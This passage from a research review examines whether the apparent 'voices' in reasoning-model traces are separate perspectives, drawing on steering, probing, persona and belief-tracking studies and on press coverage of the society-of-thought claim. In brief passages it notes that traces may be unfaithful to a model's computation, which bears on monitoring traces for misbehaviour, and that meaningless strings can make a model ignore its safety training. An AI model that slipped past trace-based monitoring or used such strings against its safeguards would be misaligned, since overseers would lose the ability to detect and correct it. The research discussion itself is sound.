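The labels also need checking. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined Llama Scope features in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature at layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, as its label suggested. Another, at layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When they steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. They picked such cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often labels fail. A similar check for feature 30939 would test whether it responds to surprise in other words, such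 as "that's odd", and does not respond when "oh" expresses no surprise, as in "oh, and buy some milk".

A more basic concern is that the features may not be stable units. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start reproduces only about 30 percent of its features. It also cites work in which random features did as well as trained ones on several standard tests, including one that edits a model's behaviour. A retrained autoencoder might therefore contain nothing close to feature 30939. That feature's direction would still raise accuracy on Countdown, but there would be less reason to treat it as one of the network's own components.

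### Controls that are still missing

The easiest control would add the words to the trace as text, without steering the activations. An experimenter could insert "Oh" or "Wait" at the start of sentences about as often as the steered model writes them, or begin the trace with "Okay, so I have this problem". If accuracy rose to around 55 percent, the words or the style would be enough to explain the effect. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, since models respond less to text they would not have written. The opposite test would keep the steering and block the marker words from the output. If accuracy still rose, the gain would have to come from something other than those words.

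Another control would match the amount of checking. The experimenter could let the unsteered model continue, or start again, until it had made as many attempts and used as many tokens as the steered one. Suppose steered traces average 20 attempts and solve 55 percent of the puzzles. If unsteered traces extended to 20 attempts also solve 55 percent, steering helped only by making the model keep trying. If they solve 40 percent, the 15-point difference comes from better attempts or better use of the checks.

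The choice of task also matters. Kim and colleagues steered the feature only on Countdown, where the solver can immediately check each attempt and keep trying until one succeeds. Repeated attempts help much less with factual recall, and an expression of surprise might even lead the model to abandon a correct answer. A feature that improved reasoning in general should help with both kinds of problem.

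None of these controls would show whether there are two voices to steer. Testing that requires at least two directions, one for each apparent voice. For the recalculator and the rule-keeper from the proposed deletion experiment, each direction could come from the activations during that critic's lines. If the voices are distinct, steering towards the recalculator should reduce missed arithmetic slips and leave broken rules about as common as before, and steering towards the rule-keeper should do the reverse. The experimenter should derive the directions from lines in which neither critic is making a check, such as remarks on how the work is going. Directions taken from the checks themselves could produce the same selective result by representing two kinds of check, which a single reasoner also needs.

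## Probing for changes of belief and for separate speakers

Steering towards one critic rather than another makes sense only if the network represents them differently. Researchers can use a probe to check for such a difference without altering the model. So far, they have mostly used probes on the narrower question of whether anything inside the network changes when a trace reads like a change of mind.

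### Answers that come before the text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in three ways. They trained a probe to predict the model's final choice among four options from its activations up to a given point in the trace. They also cut the trace at that point and made the model answer. Finally, they showed the text up to that point to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to infer the choice from the wording or reply that it couldn't tell yet.

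On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the first steps, long before the monitor could name the choice. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), accuracy for all three started much lower and rose more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, where zero means they rose at the same rate. For R1 the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations on hard questions too. Part of the lag may come from the monitor's instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

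In one trace, R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe assigned the final answer a probability above 90 percent from the first step, and that probability hardly changed. By this measure, R1's belief stayed nearly constant through text that a reader could take for a debate between voices. Boppana and colleagues also found that stopping R1 once the probe reached 95 percent confidence kept 97 percent of its accuracy on the recall questions and saved 68 percent of the tokens.

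A probe that read a single token's activations was right only 32 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance with four options, while one that combined activations from all the tokens so far reached 88 percent. The network therefore doesn't seem to keep its answer in easily readable form at every token, and the same could be true of any information specific to one voice.

### Whether "wait" marks a change of belief

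Boppana and colleagues then had the monitor mark every step at which the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They write in the abstract that these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the counts in the paper show a smaller difference than this suggests. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on the recall questions, the probe started at 90 percent confidence or more and never fell below it. These traces had 0.020 events per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

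Turns are about twice as common when the model is less sure. The difference is clear, but far from "almost exclusively". If all of R1's traces were equally long, nearly a quarter of its turns would still fall in the steadily confident ones. The other group also includes any trace that dipped below 90 percent, so a turn in that group needn't come with a large shift.

The timing is harder to establish. Boppana and colleagues looked for turns in the reasoning within ten steps of a 20 percent change in the probability of the leading answer. On the recall questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a change as at other times. On the science questions this pattern disappeared, and for GPT-OSS it reversed. The results also varied substantially with the window size and threshold. The probe was trained only on the recall questions and was less accurate on the science ones (68 percent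 for R1 and 51 percent for GPT-OSS), which could make the timing there less precise.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, studied the word "wait". They cut traces at successive points, asked for an answer each time, and recorded the probability of the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, this probability often jumped instead of climbing smoothly. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". These labels describe only position, but the wording tends to differ too. Rethinks often open a new consideration ("Wait, but in this case"), while recalls often introduce a check of something already settled ("Wait, but let me double-check").

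They compared a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 R1 traces. The s1.1 model wrote roughly 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink in the distilled R1 was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. A small set of examples seems to be enough to teach a model to write rethinks, but not to teach it when to write them.

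This doesn't establish that "wait" causes the jumps. Every trace has a largest rise somewhere, and in a text full of "waits" one of them is likely to be nearby. A fair test would compare "wait" with other paragraph openings at the same distance from the jump. Hwang and colleagues call their analyses correlational and write that verifying what individual "waits" do would require intervening on them.

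### Uncertainty without repair

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found lower accuracy in traces with a change of strategy, which may seem odd if "wait" often accompanies real uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern. In the distilled R1, the average probability of opening a paragraph with "Wait" was 15 percent in correct traces and 26 percent in incorrect ones.

These findings are compatible if a turn can reflect a problem without solving it. Suppose a model is unsure on 40 percent of questions and gets half of those right, but gets 90 percent of the others right. It writes "wait" on 80 percent of the questions it is unsure about and on 10 percent of the rest, and the word never changes an answer. Traces with "wait" will then be right 56 percent of the time and traces without it 85 percent. Even if each "wait" raised accuracy on the uncertain questions from 50 to 55 percent,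 traces with the word would be right only 61 percent of the time. A modest benefit could easily be missed because the model writes "wait" more often on hard questions.

An exploratory experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests a benefit of this kind. They blocked the words most associated with wrong answers, which for the distilled R1 included "wait" and "alternatively". That model's average accuracy over three tests fell from 81.0 to 77.3 percent, and QwQ-32B's fell from 74.7 to 70.1 percent. The s1.1 model's rose slightly, from 70.2 to 71.2 percent. Awkward text may explain some of the losses, as with Hu and colleagues' ban, since the blocked words included "in" and "if".

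The link between turns and uncertainty is evidence against a version of the style-only account in which the model writes "wait" regardless of its internal state. It doesn't favour separate perspectives over a useful format as the explanation, because a single reasoner also hesitates more when unsure. Evidence for a second speaker has to come from how the network represents speakers.

### How a model represents who is speaking

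Experimenters use a positive control, a case where an effect is known to exist, to check that a method can detect that effect. Role-playing and fiction could serve this purpose for voices, because the text makes clear who is speaking.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared speakers in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. The model replied as its default assistant or in one of four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or it wrote a story with characters. The researchers used emotional prompts to bring out differences between the speakers. They collected sparse-autoencoder features at three depths in the network, from the markers between turns and from the words "you" and "I".

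The researchers filtered out most features. They dropped those that appeared only sporadically and those about equally common in every setting. For features at the turn markers, they also reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropped features that stopped responding. This left 225 of 31,357 features in the middle layer. The researchers then steered with each remaining feature to find out what it did.

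Some features gave the roles traits of the assistant, such as offering help or validating the user's feelings, and all but one of these did not change story characters. Features for such traits were active in an average of 82 percent of the assistant's replies and 57 percent of the role-played ones. In the stories, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2 percent of samples, with one exception in an early layer. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of assistant features and adds its own tone and concepts, while story characters lack the core. The assistant and all four roles also shared fewer of the filtered features in deeper layers, with 24 in the early layer, 20 in the middle and 9 in the late one.

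They also found two features linked to immersion in a character. One was active in about 8 percent of the assistant's replies, but in more than 90 percent of the replies for each role and in all the requested stories. Suppressing both features made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a part. As a control, they steered with 50 random directions per layer, none of which made the assistant appear or gave its traits to another speaker. The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B.

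The comparison with story characters is less controlled than the one between roles. When Gemma writes a story, it mostly narrates, so the markers before the story precede a narrator's text rather than a character's speech. Part of the missing core could therefore reflect the difference between narrating and replying. The stories also had different characters from the role-play. A stronger comparison would put the same janitor in both settings.

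This work provides a standard of comparison for reasoning traces but doesn't settle whether their voices are separate speakers. All the voices in a trace belong to one assistant turn, so there are no markers between them where features could be collected. An experimenter could still compare features at the word "I" in the proposer's and critic's lines. If the critic is something like an assigned role, the assistant's core features should remain, while some others should appear and disappear with the critic. If the critic is just the assistant checking its work, features for checking should change but features for the speaker should not.

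Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a more general distinction in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, between the emotions of the present speaker and those of the other speaker. They used dialogues in which each speaker's emotion was chosen independently, and derived directions for each speaker's emotion from the activations. The direction for the present speaker's anger, for example, was much the same whether the human or the assistant was talking, and nearly perpendicular to the direction for the other speaker's anger. Both directions were also much the same when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model seems to represent emotions by whether they belong to the present speaker or the other one, rather than tying them to fixed characters.

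This test could distinguish two speakers from one speaker whose mood changes. Suppose the proposer sounds confident and the critic nervous. If the network represents them as different speakers, the proposer's confidence should move from the present-speaker direction to the other-speaker direction when the critic starts. If it represents a single reasoner becoming doubtful, the confidence should fade. Mathematics traces may contain too little emotion for the test to work, so it would first need a trial on dialogues about mathematics.

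Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for an emotional state that stays active in a speaker throughout a conversation. A probe trained to tell 15 emotions apart was right 71 percent of the time when speakers showed their emotion and 39 percent when they talked about a neutral topic without showing it. Chance was under 7 percent. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. They suggest that if such a state exists, the model may store it implicitly at earlier tokens and recall it by attention when needed.

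### Characters with different beliefs

Experiments on characters' beliefs show how such recall can work. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believes a container holds. To find where the network keeps the answer, they ran it on two related stories and copied activations from one run into the other.

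In one pair, the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Its correct answer is tea, the drink it mentions first. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the second story into the model's run on the first. When they copied from a late layer, the model answered "tea", as expected if that layer already holds the answer. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Those activations evidently held a pointer to the first-mentioned drink, which is beer in the first story.

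Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The network labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the character and container labels with the label of their drink. When asked about a character, the network constructs a matching pointer, which attention uses to retrieve the drink. This is good evidence that a language model can keep two characters' knowledge separate, and the method tests what the network uses, not just what a probe can read.

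In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, however, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that a capable model had no dedicated store for a character's beliefs. Told that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red, the model correctly answers questions about both her belief and the cup's real colour. A small part of the activations carries the colour. Replacing it with the same part from an example about a red cup changed the model's answer about Anna's belief from blue to red, but it changed answers about reality with similar strength. A separate part of the activations, at the question, selects whether the model reports Anna's belief or the fact. The network then retrieves the value from the context again.

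If even a named character in a story has no store of its own, a critic in a trace should not be required to have one. A fairer criterion is that the network keeps information from the critic's earlier turns in a form that it retrieves on the critic's later turns but not on the proposer's. That would count as a persisting state for this purpose, because the stored activations remain available even though nothing is continuously active.

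Model size also affects how well a model tracks beliefs. In a related task, Steele and colleagues asked models what a character believes after seeing only one of two painters at work. Their 3-billion-parameter models failed or relied on the order of events, while the 7-billion-parameter models solved the task regardless of order. Kim and colleagues found two personas in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown. A model of that size may be a poor choice for studying separate beliefs, since it can have trouble tracking them even when the text states who saw what.

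### Roles inside a reasoning trace

The closest published attempt to probe voices inside reasoning traces comes from Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*. They defined eight roles based on stages of human problem-solving, including a Planner, a Solver, a Verifier and a Monitor. For each role, they prompted a model to behave that way and then to avoid doing so, and took the difference between the average activations as the role's direction v_k. They then measured how strongly each token's activations a_t pointed in that direction:

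s_(k,t) = (v_k · a_t) / ‖v_k‖.

The researchers did this in three reasoning models and one instruction-tuned model. On average, the Interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a trace, and the direction for the Arbiter, the role that commits to an answer, was strongest at the end. A model judge also labelled each paragraph with a role, and the researchers checked how high that role ranked among the eight in the activations. A score of 1 means the labelled role always came first, and a random order would score 0.34.

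| Model | Order from activations | Most common labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In only two models, the activations predicted the labels better than a fixed guess based on how common each label was, and the margin was narrow. The directions also overlapped a good deal. The Solver and the Verifier, the two roles nearest to a proposer and a critic, were among the closest pairs, with an average distance of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means the same line and 1 means perpendicular.

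The role directions helped predict whether an answer was correct, but not clearly better than random directions did. In the distilled R1, a strong Monitor direction at the last step was the best predictor of a wrong answer, as one would expect if monitoring tracks unresolved uncertainty. Steering roles at chosen paragraphs raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points in three models and lowered it from 53.0 to 38.5 percent in Phi-4-reasoning. Each model answered only 504 questions, so the smaller gains could be noise.

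Herrmann and colleagues write that their measure doesn't imply discrete agents or voices. It also can't test for them, because it identifies kinds of work. If the Verifier direction is strong in paragraphs 4 and 12, both paragraphs may involve checking. A different experiment would have to test whether the second check inherits anything from the first that the Solver's paragraphs in between do not.

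### Why a voice probe can succeed too easily

Suppose a model judge divides a trace between a proposer and a critic, and a probe then predicts those labels from the activations with 95 percent accuracy. This would be unsurprising, because the judge assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text contains everything needed to reproduce them. The probe may have learned only that the critic's lines begin with "wait".

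*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) illustrates a useful baseline by giving probes only the initial embeddings of the names in a question, before the network has processed any context. These probes predicted how the model would resolve a conflict between its knowledge and the context at least as well as the model itself did. The equivalent for voices is a probe given only the words of each segment. If it labels the speakers as well as a probe on deep activations does, there is no evidence that the network has added a representation of a speaker.

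Control tasks test how much a probe can learn by itself. According to *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), Hewitt and Liang proposed them in 2019 to check that a probe reveals structure in a model and hasn't merely learned the task. In the original version, each word gets a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. For voices, an experimenter could randomly assign each opening word to an imaginary speaker. If a probe scores 95 percent on the real voices and 93 on the imaginary ones, its success on the real voices is little evidence of structure in the model.

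Boppana and colleagues used a simpler control. They trained their probe on random answers, and it scored 28 percent. But no probe, however powerful, can predict random answers to new questions, so this control can't rule out that the probe works out part of the answer itself. The forced answers support their conclusion better because they come from the model.

A style-balanced test set controls for wording more directly. The experimenter rewrites half of the test lines so that the critic objects in flat prose and the proposer says "wait" and "hmm". A probe that relies on style alone and classifies 95 percent of ordinary lines correctly will get about 5 percent of the rewritten lines right, and 50 percent of the whole set. A probe that tracks the speaker should do equally well on both halves. The set should also include lines in which neither voice is proposing or checking anything, since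 a probe could otherwise pass by detecting which of those two tasks is under way instead of who is speaking.

Shen and colleagues offer another way to separate features that occur together. They predict the activations from a set of labels, rather than a label from the activations, and then leave out one label at a time. Applied to a trace, the labels could be position, opening word, type of operation and apparent speaker. If leaving out the speaker doesn't make the prediction worse, the speaker label explains nothing that the others don't. Shen and colleagues point out that this method is still observational, so it can't show what the network uses.

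That last gap affects every probe. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) decodes a model's beliefs about a user, but reports that its probes can't show whether those beliefs play any part in the model's predictions. Only an intervention can establish whether they do.

### A persistence test

An experiment on persistence could adapt the swaps that Prakash, Steele and their colleagues used. Researchers would change the network's representation of what one voice believes, then check which voices' later turns change.

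The belief could be about whether every number must be used in Countdown. The experimenter would use a prompt that leaves this open, and choose traces in which the proposer and the critic each state early on that every number must be used. The donor would be a matched trace in which the critic says that some numbers may be left out. The experimenter would copy the part of the donor's activations that carries this belief into the critic's first turn in the chosen traces, and leave the text unchanged.

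The later turns need separate scoring because each voice responds to what the other has written. If the critic's next turn changed, the proposer's reply to it would change too. So the experimenter would start two sets of continuations from the same edited trace. In one, the critic's turn begins after a fixed attempt that reaches the target but leaves out a number, and the score is how often the critic accepts that attempt. In the other, the proposer's turn begins, and the score is how often its new attempt leaves out a number. The experimenter should then repeat both with the proposer's belief edited instead.

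With invented numbers, a result in favour of separate beliefs might look like this:

| Belief edited | Critic accepts a missing number | Proposer leaves out a number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15% |
| Random edit of the same size | 11% | 16% |
| Critic's | 42% | 18% |
| Proposer's | 13% | 45% |

Editing a voice's own belief changes its later turns by 32 points for one voice and 30 for the other, while editing the other voice's belief changes them by 3. The difference between the averages, 31 − 3 = 28 points, measures how closely each belief is tied to its voice. If both voices changed by about 30 points after either edit, the edit would have altered the model's single view of the rules. That outcome is quite likely, because the swap by Steele and colleagues affected both belief and reality.

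A persistence test would also need controls for other explanations. A later critic's turn that opens with "wait" may draw attention to an earlier "wait", so the experimenter should vary the openings. The edit may also act directly on the next words. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains that the representation of a belief includes information about the next token, so steering the belief may work through that information alone. To address this, the researchers also steered in directions that leave the next-token prediction unchanged. A persistence test could do the same, and score only turns that come well after the edit.

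The same procedure should first succeed on a dialogue between two named characters who disagree about the rules. It should also fail on one person's think-aloud transcript whose lines the experimenter has assigned to two imaginary speakers. Without the first check, a null result on traces would mean little, because the original words would still be in the text and the network might recover the old belief from them.

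A positive result would show that the network tracks the two voices as if they were different people. Fictional characters might pass the same test, even if the network tracks them only to describe them. To count as a functional perspective, the critic would also have to do work that the proposer doesn't. The deletion experiment with the recalculator and the rule-keeper is meant to test this.

The experimenter can first try a simpler version, which rewrites the critic's statement of the rule in the text without directly editing the activations, and score the two voices in the same way. If the proposer adopts the new rule as readily as the critic does, the experimenter has little reason to expect that editing the activations would reveal two sets of beliefs.

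## How traces come to be read as the speech of persons

Many people describe critics and planners inside reasoning traces without first testing whether these apparent voices persist. This is easy to do because the traces use the first person and resemble the notes of someone thinking aloud. Some researchers consider the habit harmful, while others find the comparison with people accurate or at least useful. The society-of-thought claim was also stated more strongly as it moved from a paper to an essay and the press.

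### The argument against "thinking" traces

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue against attributing human qualities to the text a model writes before its answer. They call the habit wishful, find little concrete evidence to support it, and warn that it creates false confidence and may lead researchers in fruitless directions. They write "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning trace". Despite the broad title, they don't object to research on how the text helps the model, such as *Thought Anchors*, but they deny that users can rely on the text to explain an answer.

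Much of their evidence comes from their own group, including the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which small networks learned well from swapped traces. Further reinforcement learning made such networks more accurate, but the validity of their traces stayed very low. The group also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on question-answering traces whose steps could be checked. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed models trained on correct traces.

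Trace length was a poor guide to difficulty. A network trained on complex mazes failed on open grids with no maze to solve, and it often wrote extremely long traces for them, many of which continued until they reached the length limit. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) similarly warns that, in studies that match trace length to human response times, the text may reflect stylistic conventions rather than the underlying computation.

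These results show that a trace can help without being correct, but they don't show that its content is generally irrelevant. For example, correct traces helped the pretrained Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar mazes, while swapped traces did not.

Kambhampati and colleagues also discuss the "aha moment" that R1's developers described. A person may say "aha" because of a sudden change of mind. A language model, they argue, has no such internal state, and its next step differs from the last only because the text now includes "aha". They are right about the input, but the model produced the word from activations that may already have changed. Boppana and colleagues found turns in the reasoning about twice as often in traces where a probe was less sure of the model's answer. This suggests a loose link between such turns and the model's internal state, which Kambhampati and colleagues' argument rules out.

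Their own tentative explanation treats the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, added text PA is useful if

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

If a model solves 40 percent of puzzles from the prompt alone and 70 percent after some added text, the text has helped, whether it reads like a debate or like gibberish. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that strings with no meaning to a person can make a model ignore its safety training. Their explanation is close to the useful-format account, which holds that "wait" helps because of what usually follows it in human writing, but theirs doesn't require the text to mean anything to a reader.

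### The harms they describe

The best-supported harm is misplaced trust. Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment by members of their group in which people judged answers they couldn't check. Participants were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they also saw the trace, or a summary of it, than when they saw the answer alone.

Making traces more readable may also make them less useful for training other models. In another of the group's studies, student models trained on R1's long traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

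Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that depending on traces for safety monitoring is unwise, and they recommend checking the answer instead. Checking the answer works well for a puzzle or a proof, but it helps less when the question is why a model took some action. Korbak and colleagues have that kind of case in mind when they recommend watching traces for intended misbehaviour. Such monitoring doesn't require anyone to believe that persons are speaking in the trace.

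They also criticise the society-of-thought paper by name, as one of several analyses that are often qualitative and don't connect the story in the trace to the final result. This criticism is fair for the judge's labels, but they overlook the steering and training experiments, in which Kim and colleagues intervened and accuracy changed. Those experiments connect accuracy to conversational text, though not to speakers.

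### Reasons to keep some mental vocabulary

On hard problems, traces can carry a good deal of information. When R1 worked on graduate-level science questions, a monitor reading its text could identify the answer about as quickly as a probe reading its activations. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as logical steps, but it accepts the sceptics' main point that they don't faithfully explain the computation. Similarly, a person may need to write down partial sums to reach a total, but those sums don't record how the person added each pair of digits.

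Human comparisons have also led to useful methods. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, encourage alternatives to treating LLMs as humanlike, but they list chain-of-thought reasoning among the successes of that approach.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a test that helps to separate useful mental terms from misleading ones. He complained about programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood. They should call it "G0034", he wrote, and see if they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The term "checking" passes this test for the attention heads that Lee and colleagues found in their Countdown model. Switching off these heads stops the model from accepting correct solutions, whatever the heads are called, and refusing to call this checking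 would hide what they do. The "critical verifier" in R1's chemistry trace has not passed such a test, because the evidence for it is the judge's reading of the text.

Role play offers a position between these views. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. Words such as "believes" and "wants" then apply to the character, without implying that the model has human beliefs or desires. In one of their examples, the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object before the game starts, but a model may not settle on one and may only give answers that fit many objects. If a user regenerates the reveal several times from the same point in the game, the model can name a different object each time.

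The critic in a trace could be a character of this kind, whose lines are consistent but don't come from a settled view. An experimenter could test this by taking a trace where the critic objects to an attempt without saying why, then resampling the critic's next turn many times. If the stated reason varies as widely as the earlier text allows, the objection probably wasn't based on a particular standard. The role-play framing doesn't predict the result, since a model might play a character with or without keeping a separate record of that character's beliefs.

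### Where researchers disagreed in mid-2026

None of the researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* denied that reasoning models can produce significant and accurate results, but they disagreed about how the reasoning text contributes to them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that generating the text improves accuracy, but that it isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

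Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended the human comparison most directly. In May 2026 one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote using another of its models, instead of the original trace. The summary can't show whether the trace contained distinct voices, because the rewriting could have added or removed them. The correct proof can't show this either, because it is compatible with all three accounts of the voices.

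Bubeck also dismissed earlier critical results, saying they came from a training quirk in obsolete models. The other researchers agreed that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest ones. Positive findings about voices may not apply to them either, since Kim and colleagues ran their causal experiments on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable too. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post that largely agrees with Kambhampati and colleagues, cites psychological research in which people made up plausible explanations for their own behaviour. An unfaithful trace therefore doesn't prove that a model can't reason, just as a mistaken explanation doesn't prove that a person can't. But it weakens the case for treating a trace as a transcript of inner speech.

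### How the society-of-thought claim grew

The original paper, from January 2026, already contained both a cautious and a bold version of the claim. In the discussion, Kim and colleagues write that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", or may be more than a by-product. They also take no position on whether a trace is discourse among simulated groups. In the abstract, however, they state without hedging that enhanced reasoning emerges from simulated interactions, and that conversational behaviours and roles "together account for the accuracy advantage".

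James Evans, one of the paper's authors, used stronger language in a summary, describing "internal debates among simulated agents with distinct personalities and expertise". The summary appears in the LessWrong commentary *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*. The commentator was impressed by the experiments but warns against concluding that they show multiple cognitive personas.

In March 2026 Evans and coauthor Blaise Agüera y Arcas presented the study again in an essay with Benjamin Bratton, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which also appeared in *Science*. They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks" and say they demonstrated this by priming and amplifying conversation.

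The study doesn't support that wording. R1 and QwQ-32B were more accurate than instruction-tuned models on a broad set of problems, but the evidence about why comes from an observational mediation analysis. On the best-supported figures, social behaviours account for only a little more than 20 percent of the advantage. The priming and amplifying experiments used much smaller models, mostly on Countdown. They show that conversational training or steering can raise accuracy in that setting, but not why R1 is more accurate than V3.

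Two other statements in the essay also go too far. Evans and colleagues write that none of the models were trained to produce societies of thought. R1's developers report no training on debates between characters, but they did fine-tune it on conversational examples before reinforcement learning. The essay ends with a society of thought "debating inside every reasoning model". But the original study covered two large reasoning models and a few small ones, and Hu and colleagues described a model, DAPO-32B, that reasons well with almost no conversational wording. Evans and colleagues do acknowledge that the exact nature of the behaviour is still unknown.

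### Voices in the press

VentureBeat described the judge's labels as characters who act. In its account of the chemistry problem, the planner proposed a reaction pathway and the critical verifier "interrupted to challenge the assumption". In the annotated trace, the planner's first turn proposes no reaction. It works out what the named chemicals are and ends by noting that one of them is "a diene, not aromatic". The verifier's first turn begins by repeating that point, saying that the chemical "is not aromatic; it's a simple diene". The exchange looks like an interruption because the judge put a boundary between these two sentences, which agree.

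Kim and colleagues found that early in training, models fine-tuned on monologues did better than models that had only reinforcement learning, though not as well as models fine-tuned on dialogue. The LessWrong commentator estimates from their graph that at step 40, Qwen reached about 6 percent without fine-tuning, compared with 28 percent after fine-tuning on monologues. VentureBeat also misreported this comparison, saying that the models trained on monologues did worse.

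The article also advises developers to give a model opposing dispositions, such as those of a cautious compliance officer and a growth-focused product manager. This may work for some tasks, but assigning personas lowered average accuracy in the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran among small models.

The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* was more careful. It described simulated voices with distinct personalities "essentially arguing with each other", but also noted that the researchers made no claim about whether the traces were discourse among simulated groups. It overstated the validation by mentioning agreement with "human raters", since only one person rated the traces.

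### Five errors of inference

Descriptions of traces as groups of persons often depend on one of these steps:

- From a label to an entity: a judge labels several passages "critical verifier", so the model must contain a verifier that wrote them.
- From a personality score to a personality: an error-checking passage scores 1 out of 5 for agreeableness, so a disagreeable character must have written it.
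- From a useful word to a speaker: a distilled model does worse when it can't write "wait", so the word must have belonged to a critic.
- From "we" to a group: a trace begins "we need to find a combination of these numbers", so at least two solvers must be present.
- From visible disagreement to internal conflict: R1 goes back and forth over four answers, so it must be undecided, even though a probe can read its final choice with high confidence from the first step.

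In each case the conclusion could be true, but the observation would be just as likely if it were false. Inferring that a function is missing because no voice expresses it is equally weak, since Lee and colleagues' Countdown model checks its results without a critic's voice appearing in its trace.

### A ladder of claims

The phrase "society of thought" can stand for several claims of very different strength. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

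| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The trace contains dialogue-like text | A count based on a stated definition, which independent raters can reproduce |
| The trace reads more like several authors than like one | A judge that rarely finds several voices in one person's self-correcting notes |
| The dialogue-like text affects the answer | Deletion and resampling, compared with the removal of equally informative text elsewhere in the trace |
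| The dialogue format itself helps | A comparison of dialogue and monologue versions with the same content |
| The voices do different work | Damage to each voice that mainly increases a different kind of error |
| The network represents who is speaking | A probe that still works when the voices exchange styles, and an intervention showing that the network uses this information |
| The model contains separate perspectives | Different work by each voice, a state that lasts between a voice's turns and mainly affects that voice, stability under rewording, and a gain over independent attempts |

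The last claim could be true of a model even if some of the earlier claims were not. For example, robust perspectives would survive rewording, so a model could have them even if the dialogue format made no difference to its accuracy.

The wordings from early 2026 make claims at different levels. "Might not be epiphenomenal" is a cautious form of the claim that the dialogue-like text affects the answer. "Causally accounts for" is also a claim about how much the text explains, and supporting it would require experiments on the models that have the accuracy advantage. The claim that a verifier interrupts a planner with objections of its own would need the evidence in the bottom row.
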